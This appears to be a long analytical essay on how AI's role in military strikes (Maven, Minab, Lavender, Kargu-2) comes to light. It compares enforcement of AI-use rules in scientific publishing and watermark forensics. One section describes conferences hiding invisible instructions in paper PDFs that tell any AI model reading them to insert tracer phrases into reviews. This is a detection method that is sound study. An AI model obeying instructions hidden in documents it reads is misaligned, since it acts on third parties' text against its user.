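In recent wars, outsiders have usually learned within days or weeks what a strike hit and who launched it, but only months or years later, if at all, what AI contributed. Most of what they know about AI's role comes from an official's interview, a journalist's book and insiders who spoke anonymously.

### What Maven does and where a person approves

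Several of the cases involve two US products with similar names. Project Maven is a Pentagon programme, begun in 2017, that trains computer-vision algorithms to pick out vehicles, buildings and people in drone footage and satellite images. Military staff use the results on the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the US data company Palantir. According to Air Force Times, it combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals in one display, classifies possible targets, recommends weapons and drafts strike plans. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

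People approve a target at several points. Analysts put fixed sites such as bases on a list that may be years old, military lawyers examine the list, and reviewers check each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, US doctrine leaves the final decision to a commander. Commanders can also ask for "target vetting", an optional check of whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. People have far less time for any of these checks when the software has just detected a moving vehicle.

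Accounts differ on what Claude, Anthropic's language model, does inside Maven. Albergotti writes that it scans and summarises documents. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* describes it as identifying points of interest without explicitly creating targets. Air Force Times reports that it ranks targets by importance and drafts legal justifications, and The Decoder says it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. If outsiders can't agree on what the system normally does, they have little chance of working out what it did in a particular strike.

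### The February 2024 strikes on Iraq and Syria

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to a drone attack that killed three people at a US base in Jordan. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced the strikes itself, so nobody needed to work out who was responsible.

The AI's role became public almost as quickly, because an official volunteered it. Later that month the command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, told Bloomberg that Project Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) calls this the US military's first such public statement about individual strikes.

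The US military was slower to acknowledge who had died. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student standing a few metres away. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* reports that in late 2024 a US report found it "more likely than not" that the strike had killed two civilians. A letter of condolence to al-Rawi's family followed in January 2025, and in July a Defense Department report confirmed one man's death. Airwars, a British non-profit that tracks civilian casualties, identified him as al-Rawi. In March 2026, Airwars pointed out that the military had acknowledged a civilian death in strikes for which one of its officials had credited AI.

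Airwars asked Central Command whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson replied that a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson added that Central Command had "no way of knowing whether this strike is one of the 85" that Moore had described.

The lack of any "indication" is weak evidence that AI was not used. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and says they do not examine the technology used to choose targets, so investigators would find no sign of AI even if it had been used.

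Central Command's claim to have "no way of knowing" is more troubling, and outsiders can't verify it. If it is true, the command can't check whether its own officers follow its rules on AI, and a law forcing it to disclose its records would produce nothing useful. If it is false, the command has records that link strikes to the software and chose not to consult them.

The case had few consequences for the US military. The family says it received no apology or compensation beyond the letter, which did not explain how al-Rawi had died. The Iraqi Red Crescent offered the family 250,000 dinars, about £141, to help repair its house.

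Moore had good reason to mention AI in February 2024, when the strikes looked like a success and the software made the command look modern. By 2026 the same information linked AI to a student's death, and the command no longer stood by it. Voluntary disclosure will tend to include successes and omit mistakes.

### Barisha and Somalia

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, helicopters attacked a vehicle carrying three men home from work at an olive press. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm.

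President Trump announced the raid within a day. Barakat described the attack to the US broadcaster NPR that December, but the military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results.

The AI's part in the attack did not become public until 2026, when the journalist Katrina Manson published *Project Maven*, a book about the programme. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) retells the episode. Most US surveillance was trained on the compound when Maven's algorithms detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in the attack.

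On this account, a person made the decision, but the commander might never have known about the vehicle without the software. In 2019, someone could have truthfully said that a human chose the target without mentioning how it was found. NPR's reporters had access to a survivor and a public announcement of the raid, and they were still pursuing the story in 2023, but AI's role became public only when somebody with sources inside the programme wrote about it.

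Manson also reports that Maven reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007, so Shabibi could use that date to compare the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

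| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. Had strikes remained as deadly as before, 153 of them would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher toll per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about 1 in 7 to more than 1 in 5, but this could be chance because the baseline is only 64 strikes.

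Several changes other than Maven could each have led to more strikes and more deaths. Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

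Shabibi acknowledges these other causes and writes that it is "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions while the Pentagon rarely says which strikes used AI. The figures don't support the claim that Maven made targeting more careful, but they can't refute it either, since the toll might have been higher without the software. With a list of the strikes that used Maven, researchers could compare them with other strikes made under the same rules in the same months, but after Central Command's answer about Iraq, it is unclear whether such a list exists.

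In Manson's book, Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, describes Somalia as "more of a free-for-all" than America's higher-profile wars, and Manson writes that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high" there. The early models' accuracy could fall below 30% in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes below 10%, although Manson does not give these as figures for Somalia. If armed forces try out new methods where few people are watching, outsiders will be least able to observe the software during the period when it makes the most mistakes.

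### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, at least one US Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026) describes the names and ages of the dead as the group's main contribution. Airwars has identified 157 of those killed, including 123 children aged 13 or younger.

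Investigators and reporters identified who carried out the school strike in Iran in less than two weeks. On 5 March, Reuters reported that an initial US military inquiry had found American forces likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). On 7 March, Trump said that the attack was "done by Iran". The next day, according to ProPublica, the open-source investigators at Bellingcat said they had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school. Iranian state media later showed fragments of a Tomahawk, and the United States was the only party to the war known to have these missiles. By 11 March, Turse (2026) had reported in *Pentagon Report* that military investigators attributed the strike to a US "targeting error".

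In late June, Trump still said, "I don't think it was us," according to 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026). By then, the video and the fragments had left this denial with little support outside the administration.

The origin of the error also became fairly clear. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. An Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, found that a wall separated the two by 2016. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but The Decoder, drawing on the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that nobody had connected this tool to the official target database. That database, which dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entries, still listed the site as military. A source told CNN that officials "knew within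 days" how the mistake had happened, as quoted in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

AI's role was much harder to establish. In the first days, many critics blamed Claude, whose use in a US raid in Venezuela had recently made news. Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that, according to later evidence, a chatbot apparently played no decisive role in choosing the target. Insiders also disagreed about what the target had been. In a *Washington Post* story carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), one person said the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another said an arms depot in the same area was a target and did not know whether the school had been hit by mistake or mistaken for the depot.

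Officials told reporters that an error by an AI-assisted system was unlikely, though Just Security noted that the inquiry was reportedly still considering that possibility. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cited reporting in *The New York Times* that the attack had not necessarily involved Maven's Claude-powered system. On 18 March Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed human analysts. They said the compound was probably on a list that the military had compiled over decades, and that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because even an internet search would have turned up the school.

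Officials' accounts of the Pentagon's unreleased internal review, which Bloomberg published around 20 September, gave a different picture. According to Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, the officials described outdated intelligence, misclassification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, gives more detail, though the headline overstates it. Some Central Command staff had reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. Maven had also cut the time needed to build and check target lists from hours to minutes. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds.

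Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software had been at fault. It has since added functions to Maven that re-check the intelligence behind a target.

The accounts from March and September conflict less than they seem to. Albergotti's sources attributed the error to old data that people had failed to correct. The officials in Bloomberg's account also explained why nobody caught it, partly by saying that staff had little time and trusted the software to do a check that it didn't do. So AI can contribute to a bad strike without proposing the target. This kind of contribution is especially hard to prove, because a record of Maven's recommendations might show nothing unusual. Investigators would have to ask staff what they believed the software would do and how long they spent on each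 target.

All of this depends on accounts from people the public can't identify or question. Some may want to protect a programme they helped build, and others may want to spread the blame.

In September, UN-backed experts cited possible US war crimes in the Iran strikes. Such a finding concerns the attack and the precautions the attackers took, so it does not depend on proving that AI was involved.

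The Pentagon has apparently not published its report, which could settle more. In July, Democratic senators demanded the findings within a week. In September, officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. In October, IBTimes UK's *Hegseth Advisers Plan to Withhold Report on US Strike* (2026) reported that top officials intended to withhold it until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest. There was still no sign of the report by early December.

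### Lavender

In Gaza, the public learned about AI's role in the campaign as a whole, but not in any particular strike. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* and the Hebrew news site *Local Call* published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that identifies people as suspected militants. Two of their main claims, repeated by Airwars, are that Lavender at one stage identified 37,000 potential targets from their apparent links to Hamas, and that one officer spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. The officer admitted adding only a formal sign-off to the decision.

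At 20 seconds each, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 6,200 hours, or a month's work for 40 people. This calculation is rough, because a careful review of one person might take hours and an army at war is short of trained analysts. But it suggests that the army could have spent much more than 20 seconds on each name.

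The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The army's account of its rules and the officer's account of 20-second approvals could both be accurate if officers did not follow the rules.

The officers' testimony is stronger than most of the evidence about Minab because they gave unflattering accounts of their own actions. But outsiders can't connect it to particular deaths. A family whose home was bombed can't show that Lavender had listed one of its members. Airwars notes that Israel has never officially acknowledged killing civilians in AI-assisted strikes.

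### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The allegation that no person approved the Kargu-2 drone's attacks is more serious than any of these. The UN panel of experts published it in 2021, about a year after the fighting near Tripoli, and the manufacturer disputed it. Neither side has since produced evidence to settle the matter.

The panel's main task was to monitor an arms embargo on Libya. Photographs and wreckage can show that drones were in the country, which was enough for that purpose. But whether a drone attacked on its own depends on a setting that someone chose before or during the flight. The panel could therefore document a breach of the embargo far more convincingly than a breach of any norm on autonomous weapons.

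No government or company is known to have been penalised for the alleged autonomous attacks. The case became a standard example in debates about a treaty, where campaigners cite it as the first autonomous attack on people and sceptics reply that nobody has shown that it was one.

### How long each fact took to emerge

| Case | The act | The actor | The AI's role | Main source on the AI's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
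| Somalia, from December 2017 | Recorded strike by strike | Often only alleged | 2026, for Maven's presence; unknown for any single strike | A journalist's book |
| Barisha, October 2019 | October to December 2019; the military disputes the harm to civilians | October 2019 | 2026 | The same book |
| Libya, March 2020 | 2021 | 2021 | Alleged in 2021, never settled | A UN panel |
| Gaza, from October 2023 | At once | At once | April 2024, for the campaign; unknown for any single strike | Intelligence officers |
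| Iraq and Syria, February 2024 | Strikes at once; al-Rawi's death acknowledged by January 2025 | At once | February 2024 for the operation; unsettled for the strike that killed al-Rawi | An official's interview |
| Minab, February 2026 | At once | 5–11 March 2026 | Conflicting accounts from March, a fuller one in September, no published official finding | Anonymous officials |

Only the Barisha case publicly links AI to a specific attack with known victims, and that link depends on a single book. In the formal model, the probabilities of establishing the act and the actor at Minab were close to 1, but the difficulty of establishing the AI's role lowered the overall probability of detection.

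Physical evidence did not reveal the AI's role in any of these cases. Video, fragments and satellite images identified the missile that hit the school and showed why the target data were wrong, but all that is known about Maven's role came from people with inside knowledge. The table probably makes disclosure look more common than it is, because it includes only cases in which someone eventually spoke. Shabibi notes that the number of US strikes in Iraq and Syria that used Maven remains classified.

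### Whether people really decide

The military says that people decide and AI saves them time. Karen Gibson, a former director of intelligence at Central Command, said a few weeks after the Minab strike that a commander would ultimately be responsible, "not a machine or a software engineer". Ukrainian drone companies told Air Force Times that they also always leave the final decision to an operator. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who then led the agency in charge of Maven, said that a team of 20 using the software had outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell for the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

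Critics argue that if 20 people do the work of 2,000, each has to answer for 100 times as many targets, and approval may become a formality. The Lavender officer described approval that was already a formality. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, who does not oppose military AI, also warns of "short-circuiting critical human review".

Reviewers need enough time, information and freedom to reject a recommendation. An army could measure the time they spend, the files they open and the number of recommendations they reject. But a low number of rejections might mean that the software is good or that the reviewers are careless. A better test would be to add known mistakes to the queue and see how many the reviewers catch, as airports do when they show baggage screeners images of fake weapons. Without such results, an outsider has little reason to accept the military's assurance,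 or to assume that reviewers in every army work like the Lavender officer.

The Minab strike partly supports each side. The pace of the first day left little time to check a target, as critics would expect. But slower human review had also failed. The Decoder reports that staff had reviewed the building several times before the war and nobody had corrected the database. The school had its own website, so a simple automated search might have caught the error that years of human review missed, and saved the children. A rule that a person must approve every target would not have prevented the strike, because as far as anyone knows, a person did approve it.

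This is awkward for supporters of human control, though it doesn't defeat their case. They can reply that human approval should mean a real check, with current images and enough time. But a norm requiring such a check is harder for outsiders to monitor than one requiring only a signature.

### Blame for the deaths and blame for the AI

Most of the condemnation after Minab concerned the deaths and the carelessness behind them. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) criticised the use of outdated intelligence and the failure to take all feasible precautions. The UN-backed experts wrote of war crimes. But more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. Air Force Times reported later in March that the lawmakers were still waiting for an official explanation.

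In March, within weeks of the strike, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven an official programme of record and called for all branches of the armed forces to adopt it by September. Any damage the strike did to Maven's reputation did not deter the officials who decide whether to buy it. The Pentagon had meanwhile cut Central Command's civilian casualty team from ten people to one.

Officials called an AI error unlikely, and insiders blamed the analysts. One might have expected a government that could not credibly deny the strike to blame the software instead. Leaders who plan to rely on Maven have a reason to defend it, but officials would have given the same answer if the analysts really were at fault, so their statements are weak evidence of their motives.

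The early suspicion of Claude shows that part of the public is ready to condemn AI targeting when it believes it has found a case, and that people easily accuse the wrong system when they have no evidence. Anyone who remembers that mistake has a reason to dismiss the next accusation, including the better-supported account of overreliance on Maven that came out six months later.

Google faced the clearest consequences for the use of AI itself, before the public knew of any death linked to Maven. In 2018, employees protested against the company's work on the project, some resigned, and Google pulled out. The employees objected to the use of AI for lethal purposes, whatever the results, and they could pressure their employer directly. But Palantir took over the work, and the programme continued.

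AI use has drawn so little blame partly because it is hard to see, but also because there is still no agreed norm that most of these strikes clearly violated. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Shabibi's reporting, the definition of autonomous weapons in the UN talks covers only systems that both select and strike a target. It would therefore exclude Maven and, on the same reading, Lavender. Of the systems discussed here, it would cover only the Kargu-2 in its autonomous mode.

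The February 2024 strikes help to distinguish the lack of a norm from a lack of evidence, because the AI's role in them was public within the month. The disclosure did not stop Maven's spread, and its user base has since more than quadrupled. Moore presumably volunteered the information because using AI to find targets did not seem like something to hide.

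## What happens to civilian rules on AI use that are hard to enforce

Unlike military targeting, scientific publishing has explicit rules on AI use and enough cases for researchers to estimate how often people break them. Most leading journals let authors write with AI if they declare it. Many conferences ban or restrict AI use by peer reviewers, the researchers who advise on which papers to accept. Nobody observes authors and reviewers as they work, but the text they produce often carries statistical traces of AI.

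### Declared and estimated use in papers

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, studied 5,114 leading journals and the 5.2 million papers they published between January 2021 and June 2025. About 70% of the journals had an AI policy in January 2025, and nearly all of those policies required authors to declare AI use. He and Bu estimated actual use by finding the mix of human and AI writing that best explained the wording of the abstracts, and counted declarations by searching the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023. Only 76 of those papers, about one in 1,000, declared AI use. The declaration rate had risen to 0.43% by the first quarter of 2025, but estimated use was still about 40 times higher.

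The 40-to-1 ratio is rough. He and Bu looked for declarations only in the methods and acknowledgements sections, while some journals collect them in a submission form that readers never see. They also couldn't tell light polishing from wholesale writing. But their estimate measures AI's share of the text, so if many papers contain a little AI writing, the share of papers that used it is higher than the estimate.

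AI writing spread equally fast in journals with and without a policy. This doesn't show much by itself, because requiring authors to declare AI use doesn't ban it. The 76 declarations are more informative. Two-thirds appeared in journals with a policy, and about 70% of journals had one, so authors seem to have declared AI use no more often where they had to. The sample is small, though, and He and Bu didn't know when each journal adopted its policy.

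Medical publishers that ask every author directly get more declarations, though probably still far fewer than they should. BMJ Group made disclosure mandatory in April 2024. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues found declarations in 5.7% of the 25,114 papers submitted to its journals between then and November (*Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*). In surveys, 50–76% of researchers say they use AI in their research, but they may not use it for every paper. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues found that declarations at 13 JAMA Network journals rose from 1.6% of manuscripts in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025 (*Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*).

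Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, ran an AI-text detector on submissions to 10 American Association for Cancer Research journals and flagged 23% of the abstracts from 2024. The detector had flagged only 0.22% of abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, so false alarms explain little of this. Price (2025), in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*, quotes *Nature* as reporting that less than 25% of authors disclosed their use of AI, although the association required it. Outside science, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) estimates that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of recent US newspaper articles.

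Declarations were far more common at two computer science conferences. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found them in 40% of the papers accepted in 2025 by EMNLP, a language-processing conference, and in 64% of the 19,525 papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Most of these authors declared modest use. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that only 9% of ICLR submissions were more than half AI-written.

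Readers can learn little from declarations even when the rate of declaration is high. Mohapatra and Pruthi found an identical three-paragraph statement in 95 ICLR submissions, and the repetition was not explained by submissions having authors in common. Many authors may have pasted the statement in to satisfy the rule.

### Whether honesty costs trust

Authors who expect readers to rate AI-assisted work lower have a reason not to disclose it. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported 13 experiments in which participants judged people in various jobs, such as professors and analysts. Participants consistently placed less trust in those who disclosed using AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. They placed the least trust in people whose AI use was exposed by someone else.

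The extra penalty for exposure helps the norm only if exposure is likely. Suppose an author loses one unit of trust by disclosing AI use and two by being exposed. Concealment then loses less trust on average when the chance of exposure is below 50%, and at most journals it is far below that.

Mohapatra and Pruthi describe a more encouraging experiment, by Akpinar and colleagues, on research summaries. Readers rated abstracts labelled as written by people and edited by AI highest for clarity, and those labelled as fully AI-written lowest for quality and trust. Readers speculated about the source of unlabelled abstracts, and a label ended the speculation and raised trust. So writers can also lose trust by not disclosing whether they used AI, once readers suspect everyone of using it.

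These results are compatible if the penalty depends on what people disclose. Among the ICLR papers with a declaration, 96.5% mentioned editing the text, which researchers in Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey thought hardly needed declaring. Only 2.1% mentioned generating synthetic data, which the same researchers thought most needed declaring. Authors may be declaring only harmless uses, or they may use AI mostly for editing.

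### AI-written peer reviews

Estimates of AI use in peer reviews are high too. *Gen-Review* (2025) cites an analysis suggesting that reviewers wrote about 15% of ICLR's 2024 reviews with AI assistance. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites an estimate by Pangram, which makes AI-text detectors, that AI had fully written about 21% of ICLR's 2026 reviews, or some 16,000. The two analyses used different detectors and definitions, so they don't give a reliable growth rate.

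The cancer journals had less of this, with AI text in 4.8% of reviewers' comments in 2024. In late 2023, they had banned reviewers from using AI. Evanko and Di Natale say that flagged reviews immediately dropped by more than half, but the counts they give fell from 46 to 34, or about a quarter. The number then began to rise again.

### The hidden check at ICML 2026

The best evidence on a ban comes from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which had 24,661 submissions and nearly 18,000 reviewers in 2026. Some reviewed under a ban on all AI use. The rest could use AI to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge a paper or draft a review. The organisers report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) that nobody who strongly preferred the permissive rule had to work under the ban.

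As a check, the organisers drew two phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. They then added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to human readers, for any AI model to include both phrases in its review. A reviewer who uploaded the file and pasted the output into a review would also submit the phrases. In tests, most leading models followed such instructions more than 80% of the time. A person checked every match, and the organisers estimated the chance of even one false match among all the reviews under the ban at 1 in 10,000.

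The check caught 506 reviewers, who had written 795 reviews with AI. The organisers deleted those reviews and expelled the 51 reviewers who had used AI for more than half of their reviews. Among those caught, 398 were reviewing as a condition of submitting their own work, and the organisers rejected the 497 papers tied to them, about 2% of all submissions. (The original announcement wrongly linked all 506 to rejected papers.) The rejections also punished co-authors, some of whom may have known nothing about the violation. This is harsh, but it gives co-authors a reason to monitor one another.

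The 795 reviews caught by the check were 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 written under the ban. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran an anonymous survey of reviewers who had not been caught, and ran Pangram's detector on a sample of reviews, to find out what the check had missed.

| Measure | Ban on AI | Limited use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews flagged by the hidden check | 1.5% | 2.9% (no penalty) |
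| Surveyed reviewers who admitted using AI | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Surveyed reviewers who admitted a forbidden use | 22.5% | 36.5% |
| Reviews rated human-written, for reviewers assigned to a rule at random | 48.2% | 35.4% |

These figures give a rough estimate of how likely the check was to catch a violation. About 11,000 reviewers worked under the ban. If 22.5% of those the check did not flag had also used AI, there were about 2,900 violators, and the check caught 18% of them. The estimate is much lower when based on the detector, which rated only 52.2% of reviews of papers under the ban as human-written. If all the other reviews broke the rule, the check caught about 3% of them.

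The detector may overcount violations, for example by flagging text corrected by a grammar checker, which the ban allowed. The survey may undercount them, because some people won't admit a violation even anonymously. Only 732 reviewers under the ban answered the survey, and reviewers who had won awards for their reviewing were overrepresented.

With an 18% chance of being caught, a penalty should deter people if it is about six times what they gain by cheating. Losing a paper that took months to write should easily outweigh saving a few hours, so the formal model predicts better compliance than ICML got. But 18% is an average. Reviewers who pasted in AI output ran a high risk, while those who used AI only to understand a paper, or rewrote its output, ran almost none. The check was also public knowledge for nearly the whole review period. Reviewers who admitted to inappropriate or doubtful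 use of AI often blamed their workload, a lack of time, or uncertainty about what was allowed.

Violations of rules on AI use are also common outside ICML's peer review. Kim and colleagues cite a survey of 48,340 people in which roughly half of employees reported using AI in ways that broke their organisation's rules.

Even so, the ban changed behaviour. The organisers assigned some reviewers to a rule at random, and those under the ban wrote noticeably more reviews that the detector rated human-written. When Kim and colleagues asked reviewers who had not used AI why they abstained, 62% mentioned the rule. Some of them may have feared the penalty, but others said that they distrusted AI's judgement or that reviewing is a job for people. These convictions act like the inner penalty in the formal model and probably explain why reviewers followed the rule as well as they did when so few violations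 could be detected.

The ban made almost no difference to the share of papers accepted. Among papers randomly assigned to a rule, 27.0% were accepted under the ban and 26.5% under the permissive rule. An outsider who saw only the decisions could not have told which rule the reviewers were under or which reviewers had broken it.

### How organisers changed the rules

Conferences and journals have often responded to widespread AI use by permitting more of it. ICML banned reviewers from using AI in 2025, then introduced an option that permitted some uses a year later. The researchers He and Bu found that nearly 800 more journals required disclosure of AI use in October 2025 than in January, while bans remained rare. But relaxing a rule does not end violations. Under ICML's permissive option, 24% of surveyed reviewers said they had used AI to brainstorm feedback or questions, and 15% to identify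 a paper's strengths or weaknesses, although the rules forbade both.

ICLR shifted its enforcement from how people produced their work towards the quality of what they submitted. It let authors and reviewers use AI if they declared it, and warned in November 2025 that it would reject papers with extensive undisclosed use. But in practice it concentrated on poor reviews and on references to papers that do not exist (ICLR, 2026). Anyone can verify that a reference is invented without knowing whether AI wrote it. Software flagged suspicious references, at least three people checked each flagged paper, and ICLR rejected those confirmed to contain invented references.

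NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, became stricter about position papers, which argue for a viewpoint. It required authors to write the text themselves and use AI only for minor edits. NeurIPS (2026) reports that the organisers used Pangram's detector to reject 178 submissions to this track, 18.4% of the total. For another 123, they asked for a provenance record, in this case a version history showing the paper before and after AI edits. This puts the burden of proof on the accused authors, who may not have kept such a history.

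The track also made hiding AI use riskier than declaring it. The organisers normally took no action when a paper's detector score was below 80%, but they rejected 22 papers with scores of 50% or more because the authors had denied using AI or declared nothing. Other organisers could copy this rule to counteract the incentive to hide AI use.

NeurIPS also forbids its reviewers to share submissions with unapproved AI models, and it enforced this rule with hidden instructions like ICML's. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that one reviewer, Sören Auer, noticed the instructions and at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted them. Auer later withdrew the objection, but his mistake shows that secret checks can lead to false accusations. He also complained that the check treats reviewers as suspects.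 Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort, said that researchers there had overwhelmingly supported that effort.

People complied more when they had chosen the rule. At ICML, the detector rated 59% of reviews as human-written when the reviewer had asked for the ban, and 47% when the reviewer had only accepted it. People who ask for a ban probably dislike AI anyway, so the choice itself may have had little effect. Declarations of AI use were most common at ICLR, which encouraged authors to include a separate section for them. But ICLR's authors are mostly AI researchers, who may be less ashamed of using AI than cancer specialists are.

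### What does not carry over to states

Conferences can punish people who break their rules. ICML wrote the rule, controlled the files, ran the check and rejected papers within weeks, and its reviewers needed its approval to publish there. No international body has comparable power over a major army, and no army would let outsiders plant a check in the data its targeting software reads. If ICML missed most violations despite these advantages, a norm on military AI that relied on detection alone would probably do worse.

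States also have far more to gain from breaking a rule. A reviewer who does so saves a few hours, while an army that stops checking its software's targets may believe that it is saving its own soldiers or winning a war. Deterring the army therefore requires a higher probability of detection. The army would also try much harder than a reviewer to hide a violation.

Finally, there are far fewer states than reviewers. Kim and colleagues could estimate the share of violators because they had thousands of people to survey and could compare randomly assigned groups. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and an estimate that a fifth of them let software make launch decisions would be useless if it didn't identify which ones. But because there are so few, intelligence agencies can study each state much more closely than a conference can study its reviewers.

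## Whether forensic methods can recover the AI's role

ICML's organisers could set up their check before anyone broke the rule, but an investigator working after a strike, a cyberattack or a poisoning has to use whatever evidence remains. Some of it may be in the text, program, molecule or machine that AI may have helped to make. The rest is in records, such as a company's account data, an army's logs or measurements of the computers that ran the model.

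A 1987 treaty banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads emitted. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) cite this case in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* and point out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check independently. No equivalent measurements exist yet for AI systems.

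### Watermarks

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has required AI providers to mark their systems' output so that software can recognise it. Google has watermarked text from its Gemini models since 2024, and Anthropic now does the same for Claude.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Often several tokens would work equally well, and the model picks one using a random number. A watermarking system computes that number from a secret key and the preceding words. Readers don't notice the watermark, but anyone with the key can check whether the tokens match the key more often than they would by chance.

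Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather, which could continue with either "grey" or "overcast". There is no such choice after "2 + 2 =". Short passages, bare facts and most computer code offer few such choices, so they carry a weak watermark or none. The same must be true of a list of target coordinates, because changing a digit would move the strike. The legal justifications that Claude reportedly drafts inside Maven are ordinary prose and could carry a watermark, if the version of Claude on the military's network applies one.

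Outsiders can't measure how reliable the companies' watermarks are, because the companies have not released the samples needed to test them. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, instead tested the public version of Google's method, on which Anthropic's watermark is based, with two open-weight models. When set to flag 1% of unmarked texts by mistake, the detector recognised 39% of marked 200-token passages and 56–59% of marked 400-token passages. On code it did little better than guessing, partly because at least a quarter of the programs were identical with and without the watermark.

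*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) judged a toolkit version of the same method unfit for use as forensic evidence. The toolkit returned "uncertain" 80% of the time and had a false positive rate of 5.4%. One text it wrongly flagged was a standard typing-test sentence. The companies' own detectors may be better than these public versions, but nobody outside the companies can confirm this.

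Investigators can infer little about responsibility from even a clear watermark match. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains that a match means only that Claude may have processed the text, perhaps just to translate or proofread it. The watermark doesn't identify the user either. Nemecek and colleagues note that a company could trace a text to its source by giving each customer a different key, and that no outside test could reveal whether it does. Separate keys would help investigators establish who used the AI as well as the AI's role, but would also help governments trace dissidents.

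The absence of a watermark proves even less, since the text may be too short to carry a detectable one or may come from another company's model. For now, only selected organisations, including regulators, police, the media and researchers, have access to Anthropic's watermark detector.

### Detectors for unmarked text and code

Other detectors need no key, because they look for stylistic habits common in AI writing. OpenAI withdrew a detector of this kind in 2023 because of its low accuracy, but the best ones have since improved greatly.

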